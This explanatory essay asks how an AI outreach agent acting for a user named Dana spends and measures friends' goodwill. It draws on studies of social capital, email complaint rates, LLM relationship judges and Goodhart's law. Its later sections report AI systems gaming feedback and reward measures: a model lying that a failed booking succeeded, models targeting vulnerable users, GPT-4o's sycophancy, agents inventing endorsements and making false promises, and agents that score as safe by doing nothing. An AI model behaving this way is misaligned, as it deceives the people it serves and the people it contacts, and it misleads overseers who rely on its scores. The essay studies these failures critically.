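Dana could have the agent maintain friendships as well as draw on them. It could congratulate Leo on a new job, comment on Priya's photographs and ask after Sam's mother. If the agent's requests use up goodwill, these messages might restore it.

*Social Media Clones* (Liu, Shirvani and colleagues, 2025) explored this idea in interviews with 32 users of Facebook, X and LinkedIn. The interviews covered eight imagined uses of a "clone", an AI stand-in built from a person's own data. In one, called Clone Housekeeping, the clone reacts to friends' posts and comments on them so that the person seems active. In another, it introduces the person to new contacts. Fourteen participants considered having such a clone, and 18 of their friends considered dealing with one.

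Participants saw the convenience, but the clones threatened people's authenticity and made others online more sceptical. Users tended to act more like their clones to avoid awkward mismatches. If Dana's agent always remembers birthdays, she may feel she has to know about them when she meets her friends. That might make her a better friend, but it's probably not what she wanted from an assistant. The clones were drawings in a workbook, except for a chatbot that the friends could try, so the interviews are better evidence of what people expect and worry about than of what would happen to a friendship after a year.

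Sending notes automatically may also make people appreciate them less. Liu, Rim and colleagues think that people appreciate an unexpected message partly because it surprises them. A note that arrives on the first of every month will soon stop being a surprise, and recipients may value it even less if they learn that an AI wrote it. Dana also has less need for monthly notes if old friendships survive years of silence as well as the executives' did.

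A reminder avoids most of these problems. The agent could tell Dana that she hasn't spoken to Ruth for six weeks and that Ruth's exhibition opens on Friday, then let Dana decide what to do. Reminders like this don't bother Ruth at all, and they take only a little of Dana's patience.

### A perfect score for doing nothing

Tests of agent safety can hide all these losses. In *SafeAgent* (2025), Zhou, Wang and colleagues observe that an agent would be 100 per cent safe and completely useless if it answered every instruction with "Final Answer", the phrase that ends a task, and so never took any action.

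They therefore had people check separately whether agents finished their tasks. Their training method taught small models to recognise and correct dangerous actions. On one set of tests, it raised the share of risky situations that the model GLM-9B handled safely from 36 to 78 per cent, and the share of tasks the model completed from 52 to 80 per cent. The other three models also improved on both measures, so making an agent safer doesn't have to make it less useful.

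A completion score penalizes an agent that does nothing, but it may not reveal that the user's instruction was too cautious. If Dana tells her agent to invite no more than five acquaintances and it politely invites five, it gets full marks for both safety and usefulness, even though Dana ends up with only one speaker on average.

The same thing happens if Dana compares arrangements by adding up bad messages and minutes of review. An agent that sends nothing scores zero on both, which is the best possible result. Suppose again that a good message is worth 20 minutes to her and a bad one loses her 500. If two of 100 drafts are bad, sending them all without review gains her 1,960 minutes and loses her 1,000. Sending none forgoes a net gain of 960 minutes, or 16 hours.

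On those figures, sending an unread message is better than sending nothing as long as fewer than about one in 26 such messages are bad. For Ruth, whose friendship Dana values at 50 hours, the limit is about one in 150.

A fair comparison would start with what Dana gains from accepted requests, then subtract the harm from bad messages, her review time and whatever she loses through delay. It would have to include requests the agent held back and old contacts it never suggested. It would also have to run long enough to include Ruth's reaction to the tenth favour, because the experiments on helping mostly measured the first. If it counted other people's interests too, it would add the pleasure of those who were glad to help and subtract the time of the 48 who weren't going to help.

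The held-back requests are the hardest part to count, but Dana could sample them. Suppose a cap stops 25 invitations to acquaintances per event. The software could pick five at random, send them anyway and record how many people accept. If one does, Dana is probably losing about five speakers per event to the cap. One event isn't enough to tell, since all five would decline about a third of the time even if the true acceptance rate were 20 per cent. After ten events she would have sent 50 extra invitations. At a 20 per cent rate she could expect between 5 and 15 acceptances, enough to distinguish that rate from one of 2 per cent.

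She would learn much less about the harm. If one invitation in 50 offends somebody, the whole trial would offend about one person, who might never mention it.

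## Can goodwill be measured?

To measure the harm an agent's messages do, Dana would need to know what Ruth thinks of her after reading one. Asking Ruth would be one more request, and Ruth might say everything is fine just to be polite.

A measure of goodwill that replaces asking people directly must meet three conditions. It must track one relationship, because pleasing Nadia doesn't repair things with Omar. It must change soon after a message, or the agent will send many more before it learns the effect of the first. The agent must also have access to it. Sociologists, economists, mail providers and AI researchers have candidate measures, though they built most of them for other purposes.

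### Asking whom Dana knows

The sociologist Nan Lin measured social capital with the position generator, in which an interviewer goes through a list of occupations and the respondent says whether a relative, friend or acquaintance has each one. The usual scores are the number of occupations in which the respondent knows someone, the highest status among them, the range from lowest to highest, and the average. Suppose Dana knows a lawyer, a teacher, a nurse and a cook. One Dutch survey gives these jobs status scores of 83, 66, 38 and 30, so Dana's count is 4, her highest score is 83, her range is 53 and her average is about 54.

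These scores depend partly on which occupations are on the list. Marsden and Baum (2023) examined this in *Occupational Selection and the Reliability of Position Generator Measures of Social Capital*, using the answers of 998 Dutch adults about 30 occupations. They sorted the occupations into 15 similar pairs, split each pair between two lists in all 16,384 possible ways, and compared people's scores on the two lists each time. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the median for the number of occupations was 0.71, just above the conventional minimum of 0.70. For the highest score, the range and the average, the medians were between 0.39 and 0.46. People often know someone in one job but nobody in a similar one. Of the respondents who knew a teacher or a trade union manager, only about one in six knew both.

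Marsden and Baum project that lengthening the list to 20 occupations would make the count reliable, but that the status scores would need 30 or more. They also found the scores less reliable when they counted only ties closer than acquaintances, and those closer ties are the ones Dana most wants to protect.

But a longer list wouldn't make the position generator useful to an agent. If Ruth were a musician and stopped speaking to Dana, Dana's count would fall by one, or not at all if she knew another musician. If Ruth were only annoyed, the count would stay the same.

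The resource generator comes closer, because its questions are about help instead of jobs. In *The Resource Generator*, Van Der Gaag and Snijders (2005) asked 1,004 Dutch people whether they knew anyone who could do or provide various things. On average, respondents said yes to 76 per cent of the items. Of the respondents, 95 per cent knew someone who would help them move house, 65 per cent someone who could give them a good job reference, and 60 per cent someone who could lend them 10,000 guilders (about €4,500).

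The simplest score is the number of items a person has access to, out of 37. It was quite reliable, at 0.85, but the items didn't form a single scale. If they did, people who had access to a rare kind of help would nearly always have access to the common kinds too. Van Der Gaag and Snijders measured this with a coefficient that is 1 for a perfect scale and should be at least 0.30 for a useful one. It was 0.21 for the full set. They found four separate scales, covering prestige and education, political and financial skills, personal skills, and personal support. The reliability of these scales ranged from 0.54 to 0.70. This is another reason not to give Dana one total, since someone with plenty of contacts in politics may have nobody to ask about a quarrel at work.

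Van Der Gaag and Snijders think their respondents probably overstated the help they could get. Respondents may have assumed that an acquaintance with money would lend it, and they may not have wanted to look friendless in front of an interviewer. In Flynn and Lake's experiments, however, participants underestimated how many strangers would agree to help. Both findings can be right, because people can easily believe that somebody would lend them money and still expect each particular person to refuse.

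Dana could adapt the questions to ask only whether Ruth would give her a reference, advise her about a conflict at work, or help her move. The answers would be about one relationship, but they would come from Dana, who doesn't know how Ruth took this morning's email. Yes-or-no answers would also miss a gradual decline in goodwill, since Ruth might still agree to all three after a fourth request in a month, only less gladly. The reliability figures wouldn't apply either, because they describe how well the questions distinguish between people with different networks.

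### What a friendship can secure

Economists have tried to put a value on the relationship itself. *Trust and Social Collateral* (Karlan, Mobius and colleagues, 2009) treats a friendship as collateral that a borrower could lose by defaulting. When no court can enforce a loan, the lender can trust the borrower only up to the value of the friendships that a default would end.

Suppose Dana wants to borrow a projector from Ruth, and their friendship is worth 2 to each of them. Ruth will then lend her something worth up to 2. They also have a friend in common, Leo. Dana's friendship with Leo is worth 1, and Leo's with Ruth is worth 4. Leo can vouch for Dana. If she kept the projector, she would pay Leo up to 1 to stay friends with him, and he would pass the money on to Ruth because he has more than that to lose. The most that Ruth can safely lend is

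direct link + weakest link on the path through Leo = 2 + min(1, 4) = 3

The weakest link sets the limit wherever it falls on the path. If Dana's friendship with Leo were worth 4 and Leo's with Ruth only 1, Dana and Leo could sell the projector, split the money, and lose only Leo's friendship with Ruth. Karlan and colleagues prove that in a network of any size, the limit is the sum of the weakest links over all the separate paths between borrower and lender. If a borrower asks for more, some group that includes the borrower would gain by keeping the loan.

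The model captures how damage to one friendship can reduce what someone else will lend, which a separate balance for each person leaves out. If the agent annoys Leo, and the value of Dana's friendship with him falls from 1 to 0.5, Ruth will lend only 2.5, although the agent never wrote to her. But the model takes the value of every friendship as given, and a friendship keeps its full value until someone breaks a promise, after which it is worth nothing. The model therefore can't represent the small loss of goodwill from a mildly irritating email.

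To test the model, Karlan and colleagues used a 2005 survey of 299 households in two shantytowns in Lima. People listed up to ten community members they spent the most time with, and named those who had lent them money in the past year. The survey recorded 254 loans, averaging about $23, and 46 per cent of households had borrowed. The researchers couldn't observe the value of a friendship directly, so they used time spent together as a substitute and sorted the links into weak, medium and strong thirds.

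One more strong path to a possible lender multiplied the chance of borrowing from that person by 2.7, and one more medium path multiplied it by 1.44. Weak paths made no clear difference. Paths through a mutual friend helped about as much as direct ones. The weaker of the two links on such a path seemed to determine how much the path helped, as the model predicts. The researchers acknowledge that borrowing may also lead people to spend more time together.

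The Peruvian estimates imply that a strong link supports about 2.7 times as much borrowing as a medium one. It would be a mistake to use this ratio for Dana's invitations, where the agent stops asking close colleagues once a favour from them uses more than 2.5 times as much goodwill as one from an acquaintance. The ratio measures how much borrowing a friendship can support, but Dana needs to know how much goodwill a request uses up, and a strong friendship might well lose less from the same request. The ratio is also imprecise, because even if the estimate for strong links were exactly right, the uncertainty about medium links would allow anything from about 1.5 to 16.

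Loans can also show how much people will pay to involve a friend. J-PAL's *Valuing Trust in Shantytowns in Peru* describes a loan that required new clients to have an existing client as a sponsor. According to the abstract of *Measuring Trust in Peruvian Shantytowns* (Karlan, Mobius and colleagues, 2011), borrowers switched to a cosigner who wasn't a friend when the difference in interest was large. When the lender released the cosigner from responsibility, repayment fell only if the cosigner was a direct friend, so some borrowers had apparently been repaying for the friend's sake.

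The interest rate at which a borrower switches puts a monetary value on having a friend cosign, even if Raz would deny that this is the price of the friendship. But that value covers only one service and doesn't show how the friend felt about being asked. Dana's agent has no such offers to observe. It could use her calendar to count the hours she spends with Ruth, but Ruth would probably still come to the weekly planning meeting even if she were offended.

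### One complaint in 60

Mail providers measure annoyance every day. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* tells senders to keep the share of their messages that users report as spam below 0.1 per cent, and never to let it reach 0.3 per cent. If the rate for a bulk sender (one that sends close to 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours) goes above 0.3 per cent, the sender can't get Google's help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below that level for seven days in a row.

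For someone who sends 5,000 messages a day, the two thresholds are 5 and 15 complaints, so the rate can rise gradually and give the sender some warning. If Dana's agent writes to 60 people and one of them complains, her rate is 1.7 per cent, more than five times the upper threshold. To stay below 0.1 per cent with a single complaint, she would have to send more than 1,000 messages in a day, which is about three months' worth at 80 messages a week.

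Dana couldn't learn much from getting no complaints either. If nobody out of 60 complains, the true complaint rate could still be nearly 5 per cent, because even at that rate she would get no complaints about one time in 20. And a colleague who is tired of Dana's requests is unlikely to report her as spam.

The agent might not be able to see the rate. According to Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards*, the figures may be incomplete on days when a sender's volume is low, to protect users' privacy. Google also counts messages by domain, so if Dana writes from her work address, her colleagues' mail goes into the same total. The guidelines don't cover mail to Google's business accounts, so they exclude many of the people Dana works with.

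Microsoft Research's *Rethinking trust in direct messages in the AI era* proposes a score that individuals could use. A sender would give a message a tag linked to an account with a verified identity. The recipient would see the sender's reputation and could lower it by reporting the message as inappropriate. In one example, a supposed distant relative phones and asks uncomfortable questions about the family. The recipient sees that the caller's reputation is only medium, hangs up and reports the call.

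This design uses one public score, so a report from Ruth would damage Dana's reputation with everyone Dana wrote to afterwards. Most friends would hesitate to do that over a tactless email. The score might deter people from misleading strangers, but it would be a poor measure of any friendship.

Replies are more frequent than complaints, and each one comes from a particular person. Suppose Ruth is annoyed by one message in 20. She answers 80 per cent of messages within two days when she isn't annoyed, but only 20 per cent when she is. If she hasn't replied after two days, the chance that she is annoyed rises from 5 to about 17 per cent. These figures are invented, but the pattern is probably common. The agent has a good reason to tell Dana about a late reply, even though Ruth is usually just busy.

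### A score from minus five to five

A language model can read the messages themselves. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test in which two characters with private goals talk for up to 20 turns. One might be selling a chair for at least $90 while the other hopes to pay $80. A judge then scores each character on seven things, including how far they achieved their goal and how the relationship changed. The relationship score runs from −5 to 5, where a negative score means the relationship got worse. The judge also considers any effect on the character's reputation when giving this score.

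This is the closest thing so far to a measure of how much goodwill a message uses. To check it, Zhou and colleagues had several people rate each of 200 conversations, then calculated the correlation between their average scores and GPT-4's, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| What the judge scored | Correlation when models played the characters | When people played them |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.71 | 0.78 |
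| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Following social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Keeping secrets | 0.22 | not given |

A correlation of 0.56 means that GPT-4's relationship scores account for about 31 per cent of the variation in people's scores. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, GPT-4 would rank two conversations in the same order as people do about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The human raters agreed only moderately with each other, scoring 0.503 across all seven dimensions, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the gap between GPT-4's scores and people's may therefore come from disagreement among the raters.

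GPT-4 did worst on secrets. This matters because an agent that tells Ruth's manager about her retirement could do more harm than one that is merely pushy. When GPT-4 disagreed with people, it was more likely to score too high than too low, so a budget based on its scores would tend to record too little damage.

*SOTOPIA-π* (2024) reports correlations between GPT-4 and human raters of 0.86 for one model's conversations and 0.76 for another's, both for ratings of goals alone. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may judge relationships better, but high agreement on goals doesn't show that they do.

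Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents*, used a more recent judge, DeepSeek-v4-pro. They trained a small model to achieve its goals in conversation without wasting the other side's time. In their method, TACT, a larger model suggests a shorter version of each message and a version with a different strategy. The method simulates one reply to each version, then trains the small model towards whichever makes the most progress for its length. The table compares TACT with three alternatives on 450 conversations. Tokens are the pieces of words that a model writes.

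| Version of the agent | Goal (0 to 10) | Relationship (−5 to 5) | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.33 | −0.19 | 300 |
| Told to be concise | 4.69 | −0.01 | 235 |
| Trained on preferred stretches of dialogue | 5.28 | 1.49 | 436 |
| TACT | 5.61 | 0.82 | 281 |

TACT did best on goals, but the agent trained on preferred dialogue did more for the relationship and wrote about 50% more. In the hardest scenarios, TACT still had the highest goal score, 4.37, but its relationship score was −0.49. The agent trained on preferred dialogue scored 3.54 on goals and 0.34 on the relationship. Someone who looked only at goal scores would choose TACT and miss the difference in relationship scores, so even a rough relationship score is useful.

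A score of −0.49 is harder to interpret. Gong and colleagues had Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 score the same conversations as DeepSeek. All three judges ranked four versions of the agent in the same order on goals, but they gave TACT goal scores of 5.61, 4.19 and 5.25. The gap between the highest and lowest is wider than the gap between TACT and the untrained agent in DeepSeek's scores. Gong and colleagues also point out that agreement among the models doesn't establish agreement with people.

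The result also depends on the test. Before training, the same small model averaged −0.19 on SOTOPIA's relationship scale, which means it slightly damaged relationships. On AgentSense, which uses a different set of imagined situations and a scale from −1 to 1, it averaged 0.39, which means it clearly improved them.

The relationships are fictional. The characters have written profiles and their friendship lasts for one conversation, so no judge ever rates a tenth favour. The human raters read the messages as outsiders rather than recipients, and an outsider might have found nothing wrong with the email that forwarded the planning thread to Ruth. Dana's agent also needs an estimate before it sends anything, but the judge scores a conversation only after it has ended.

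### What people think of a sender who used AI

Ruth may also react to the fact that an agent wrote the message, regardless of its content. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) reports two randomised experiments on smart replies, the short answers that a messaging app suggests. The suggestions changed how people saw one another in both pro-social and anti-social ways, so an agent can't assume that AI help always uses up goodwill or that it never does.

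Disclosing AI use has a more consistent effect. *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, in which people who disclosed it were trusted less. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* gives three of the results.

| Who used AI | Who judged them | Fall in trust |
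|---|---|---|
| A professor, for grading | Students | 16% |
| A firm, in its advertisements | Investors | 18% |
| A graphic designer | Clients | 20% |

People who knew AI well and frequently used it reacted the same way. In *The transparency dilemma*, the academic paper on these experiments, Schilke and Reimann explain the fall in terms of legitimacy, roughly whether people see using AI for the work as proper. Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it compulsory prevented the fall.

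These are fairly large effects, but they concern professors, firms and designers, whose clients or students pay for their work or depend on it. Ruth's friendship with Dana rests on years of favours. She may not care who typed an invitation, but she may mind much more than a client would if the message was supposed to be personal. A fall of 18 per cent on a trust questionnaire doesn't show how many favours Dana would lose, or whether a tenth AI-written message does as much harm as the first.

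Keeping quiet about the agent is also risky. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI* reports findings that suggest trust falls even further when someone else exposes the use of AI. It adds that the penalty for disclosure may fade as AI becomes more common. Suppose disclosure loses Dana one unit of goodwill with each recipient and exposure loses her two. Silence then seems better if the chance of exposure is below one half, but if one of the 60 people finds out, that person may tell the others, and Dana could lose two units with many of them at once. Until someone finds out, any measure updated after each message would record no loss.

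*Full Disclosure, Less Trust*, a newer study of news readers, compared one-line notes about the use of AI with detailed ones. Trust scores on a questionnaire and subscriptions both fell only with the detailed notes, though about two-thirds of the participants preferred those notes. Readers checked sources more often with either kind of note, but in interviews they attributed this mainly to interest in the topic and secondarily to trust. An experimenter who measured only source-checking might therefore have concluded that a one-line note damages trust.

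An agent that watched Ruth's behaviour would face the same difficulty, although a reader's trust in a newspaper is very different from Ruth's patience with Dana. If Ruth starts asking Dana to confirm details by phone, she may have stopped trusting the emails, or she may be looking forward to the event.

### Ranking drafts, raising a flag and setting a price

The table applies the three conditions to the candidates an agent might use.

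| Measure | About one relationship? | Changes soon after a message? | Can the agent read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position or resource generator | No | No | Only if Dana answers the questions |
| Resource questions about Ruth alone | Yes | Only when Dana notices something | Only if Dana answers the questions |
| Time spent together | Yes | Slowly | Partly, from the calendar |
| Spam complaints | No | Within a day | Often not, at Dana's volume |
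| Late replies | Yes | Within days | Yes |
| A model's relationship score | Yes | Available before sending | Yes |

Late replies and model scores meet all three conditions, but neither directly shows what Ruth thinks. Whether they are good enough depends on how the agent uses them.

The evidence best supports using a model's score to rank drafts. If the agent has two versions of an invitation to Ruth and picks the one with the higher relationship score, a mistake leaves Dana with a slightly worse email that she might have sent anyway. The judges in Gong and colleagues' study also agreed on order much better than on amounts, at least for goals. However, the 69 per cent figure comes from comparing different conversations. Two drafts of the same invitation are more alike, so they may be harder to rank correctly, unless the judge's errors about Ruth affect both drafts equally. Ranking people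 is riskier, because if the model is wrong about whether Ruth or Sam would mind a request less, the agent asks the wrong friend.

The software can also use the score to determine when to stop and ask Dana. Suppose again that the scores follow bell curves and correlate at 0.56 with people's. If the software holds the lowest-scoring tenth of messages, it will catch about 36 per cent of those that people would put in the worst tenth. If it holds the lowest-scoring fifth, it will catch about 57 per cent. This is far better than picking messages at random, but below the 78 per cent needed for reading only flagged messages to beat reading everything carefully. Dana would do better to use the score alongside her list of important people, and to add late replies as a second reason to flag a message. She should also keep a separate rule for confidential information, because GPT-4 judged secrets poorly.

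None of these measures is good enough to set λ, the value of a unit of goodwill. Even if people's own ratings were the true amount of goodwill lost, knowing GPT-4's score would reduce the typical error in guessing them by only about 17 per cent, which wouldn't settle whether a favour from a close colleague uses 2 units or 3. A perfect relationship score would still be on a scale from −5 to 5, and Dana would have to decide for herself how many speakers a point is worth.

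Estimating how much goodwill a favour uses up would take a different kind of study, one that randomly varies how many favours people ask of their friends and then measures how much help those friends give later. LinkedIn could do something like this with unsubscriptions, because it writes to tens of millions of members and doesn't need to know any of them. With friends, the experiment would take months and might damage some friendships.

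## What happens when an agent optimises a measure of goodwill

Suppose Ruth answers Dana's emails within an hour when she is pleased with Dana and takes a day when she isn't. Her reply times are then a useful sign of her goodwill, as long as Dana's agent isn't trying to shorten them. If the agent is rewarded for quick replies, it may mark every email as urgent, and Ruth will answer quickly while growing tired of Dana. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone uses it as a target.

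### Noise, extremes, side routes and gaming

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways this happens, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the agent writes several drafts and sends the one with the highest relationship score, that draft is probably good, but it probably also benefited from a lucky error in the scoring. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of the apparent advantage is real, if the true values and the errors are independent and both follow a bell curve:

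real advantage over the average draft = advantage in score × V / (V + N)

V is the variance of the drafts' true effects and N is the variance of the errors. If scores correlate at 0.56 with the truth, as GPT-4's relationship scores did with people's ratings, the fraction V/(V + N) is about 0.31. A draft that scores three points above average should then have a true effect about 0.9 points above average. Dana gains less than the score indicates, but a higher-scoring draft is still better on average.

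Extremal Goodhart is more dangerous. It occurs when the agent pushes the measure into a range where its usual relationship to goodwill no longer holds. Warmer invitations usually please people more, but one that calls Sam the finest speaker of his generation may embarrass him. A judge that has seen mostly ordinary emails may still give that invitation the top score.

The table shows how this can affect an agent that sends the highest-scoring of several drafts. The scores again correlate at 0.56 with the true effect on goodwill, which is measured in standard deviations (the usual spread between drafts). In the last column, one draft in 200 contains a flattering lie that outscores every honest draft but lowers goodwill by 5 standard deviations. These lies are hypothetical.

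| Drafts compared | Average true effect, random errors only | Average true effect, with occasional lies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 1.4 | −1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | −5.0 |

With ten drafts, the agent comes across a lie about 5 per cent of the time. With 1,000 it nearly always does, so the more thorough agent does far more damage using the same score. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, where too much optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that the form that applies depends on the tail of the error distribution, which is roughly how common very large errors are. A judge of Dana's emails could therefore be right nearly all the time and still be dangerous to optimise, because its rare errors may be very large.

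In causal Goodhart, someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, describes a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so bases part of the grade on how many they ask. Students then ask questions that get in the way of learning. Similarly, people who like Dana may write her longer replies. An agent could lengthen the replies by putting four questions in every email, but that wouldn't make anyone like her more.

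In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different aims exploits the measure. If Sam notices that the agent stops asking favours of people who answer slowly, he may wait two days before every reply, even though he likes Dana as much as ever. If the agent sends a gift card after each complaint, Leo has a reason to complain. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to a story from colonial India, in which the British supposedly paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Dana's own agent can also exploit the measure, since she rewards it for replies and it may find ways to get them that she never intended.

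### How to improve four numbers without pleasing anyone

An agent can raise its reply rate by choosing who gets the messages. Suppose close colleagues answer 90 per cent of emails, acquaintances 60 per cent and strangers 10 per cent. If the agent writes once to each of the 60 people on Dana's list, it gets 29 replies on average, a rate of 48 per cent. If it instead sends six messages to each of her ten close colleagues, the rate starts at 90 per cent. Even if the colleagues became so tired of Dana that they answered only 60 per cent of her emails, the agent would still appear to have improved.

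Dana could prevent this by comparing each person's reply rate only with that person's own past. But the agent could still raise Ruth's rate by splitting one request into three emails that each need a short answer. It could also invent endorsements, as agents in the AI Village have done in their emails, and these might well bring more replies.

If a language model scores the warmth of replies, flattery is the obvious tactic, because people tend to return a friendly tone out of politeness. Promises may work even better. Suppose the agent tells Nadia in October that Dana would love to speak to Nadia's students in March. Nadia sends a delighted reply within minutes, and the agent gets its points. In March, Dana has to either give a lecture she never agreed to or let Nadia down, but the agent's score reflects only the October reply.

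An agent can get faster replies by setting false deadlines or by asking questions that need no thought. Someone seriously considering Dana's invitation may check a calendar and talk to their family first, while someone who isn't interested can refuse in a minute. An agent that learned only from reply times might therefore prefer requests that people turn down at once.

If goodwill is measured by complaints, the agent can improve its score by avoiding anyone likely to object. Omar, Dana's client, says plainly when something annoys him, so the agent has a reason to stop writing to him, although his frankness is useful to her. It would score better by writing to a junior colleague who is afraid to complain. If the software counts complaints per message rather than in total, the agent could also lower its rate by sending hundreds of harmless emails that nobody needs.

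Counting the total instead favours an agent that sends nothing, since its measured loss of goodwill is zero even while Ruth waits for a reply to her email. Dana can discourage this by also rewarding the agent for each speaker it finds. The agent then has a reason to look for people who won't refuse or complain, such as colleagues whose promotion depends on Dana. It might fill all five slots without a complaint, and Dana would see a perfect score.

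### What happened when researchers optimised approval

Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation can go before it does harm. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large "gold" model in place of people. They trained smaller models to predict its preferences, then chose or trained answers to please the smaller models. The gold model's score rose at first and later fell. When the researchers picked the best of n answers, the gold score followed the formula

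gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is a measure of how far the chosen answers depart from what the model would normally write. The constants α and β depend on the small model and its training data. The score peaks when d is α / 2β, and beyond α / β the answers are worse than if nobody had optimised them. The researchers fitted the formula on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted what happened with 60,000.

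Increasing the size of the small models and using more data both helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the small models did little better than chance. At 80 messages a week, Dana's agent would take about six months to send 2,000 messages, and a reply to one message doesn't show whether another version would have been received better.

These experiments used models of the GPT-3 generation, but a recent update suggests that more data won't remove the limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the real improvement grows roughly in proportion to

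√ min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is how far the optimised answers may depart from the usual ones (K is d squared in the earlier formula). When K isn't the limiting factor, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable improvement by only about 41 per cent. Their advice is to let K grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. An agent that has seen only a few of Ruth's reactions should therefore not search very hard for the email that will please her most. Both studies used a model in place of people, so neither includes the gap between what people say they prefer and what is good for them.

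In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one test, the model tried to book a trip for a user, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the model admitted it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip, or to carry on as if it had never tried to book.

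In another test, users talked about temptations such as drugs or theft, and only 2 per cent of them would reward the model for encouraging them to give in. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between it and the original model.

The simulated users were also language models, and some were instructed to behave in ways that made them easy to exploit, so the experiment doesn't show how often real people would reward such behaviour. But it suggests that an agent may learn the behaviour even if only a few people reward it. Dana's agent could use her inbox to find people who give in when pressed. If it exploited one of the 60 people it messaged, and Dana read ten of the 60 messages at random, she would have a one in six chance of seeing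 the bad one.

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model had become noticeably more eager to please, to the point of fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI had earlier blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

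OpenAI's own tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the user data. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the company had far more feedback than Dana will ever get. The comparison isn't exact, because ChatGPT was flattering the people who rated it, whereas Dana's agent would be flattering other people in her name. The update also combined several changes, so nobody can say how much the ratings alone contributed.

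In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested messages written to win over an audience, which is closer to what Dana's agent does. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts for an audience of 20 simulated people. El and Zou trained the models on the versions the audience preferred and the reasons it gave, then had GPT-4o check the models' messages for false or misleading claims.

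| Model and task | Contests won against the untrained version | Misleading messages before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Misleading claims increased in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so popularity and accuracy don't always conflict. The paper's summary makes the effect sound larger than it is. Its 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation is the increase from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent in the first row. The summary also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but those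 figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3 per cent gain increased deceptive marketing by only 5.7 per cent.

Small increases could still matter to Dana. At 80 messages a week, an increase as large as the one in Qwen's posts would add two or three misleading emails a week, and one as large as in Llama's sales pitches would add about one a month. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gains in popularity weren't limited to the simulated audience. But nobody tested whether those people would keep their preferences after learning which claims were false. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product information didn't mention. A buyer would find out when the case arrived, as Nadia would find out in March that Dana had never agreed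 to the lecture.

### A better reputation for a quarter of a cent

In these experiments the agent gamed the measure, but outsiders can too. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004, a system that records ratings of AI agents on public blockchains so that strangers can decide whether to deal with them. An agent's owner isn't allowed to rate it, but can do so by opening another account.

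Even if ratings must lie between 0 and 100, someone who wants to raise an agent's average to a target needs only

number of existing ratings × (target − current average) / (100 − target)

new ratings of 100, rounded up. An agent with four ratings that average 88 needs one more to reach 90. One with 400 such ratings needs 80. Most agents have few ratings, and for the median agent, one was enough to pass 90. The median cost of submitting a rating was $0.0027 on the blockchain Base and $0.055 on Ethereum. The system doesn't actually limit ratings to that range, so a single rating of about −155,000 could reduce the most-rated agent, with 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, to zero.

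Many people seem to have taken advantage of this. On three blockchains, between 59 and 91 per cent of reviewers shared a source of funds with other reviewers, which suggests that one person was running several accounts. When the researchers removed these reviewers on Base, 87 per cent of the rated agents had no ratings left. Shared funding doesn't prove cheating, but at least 98.7 per cent of the ratings on each blockchain also had no evidence of a payment or a completed task behind them.

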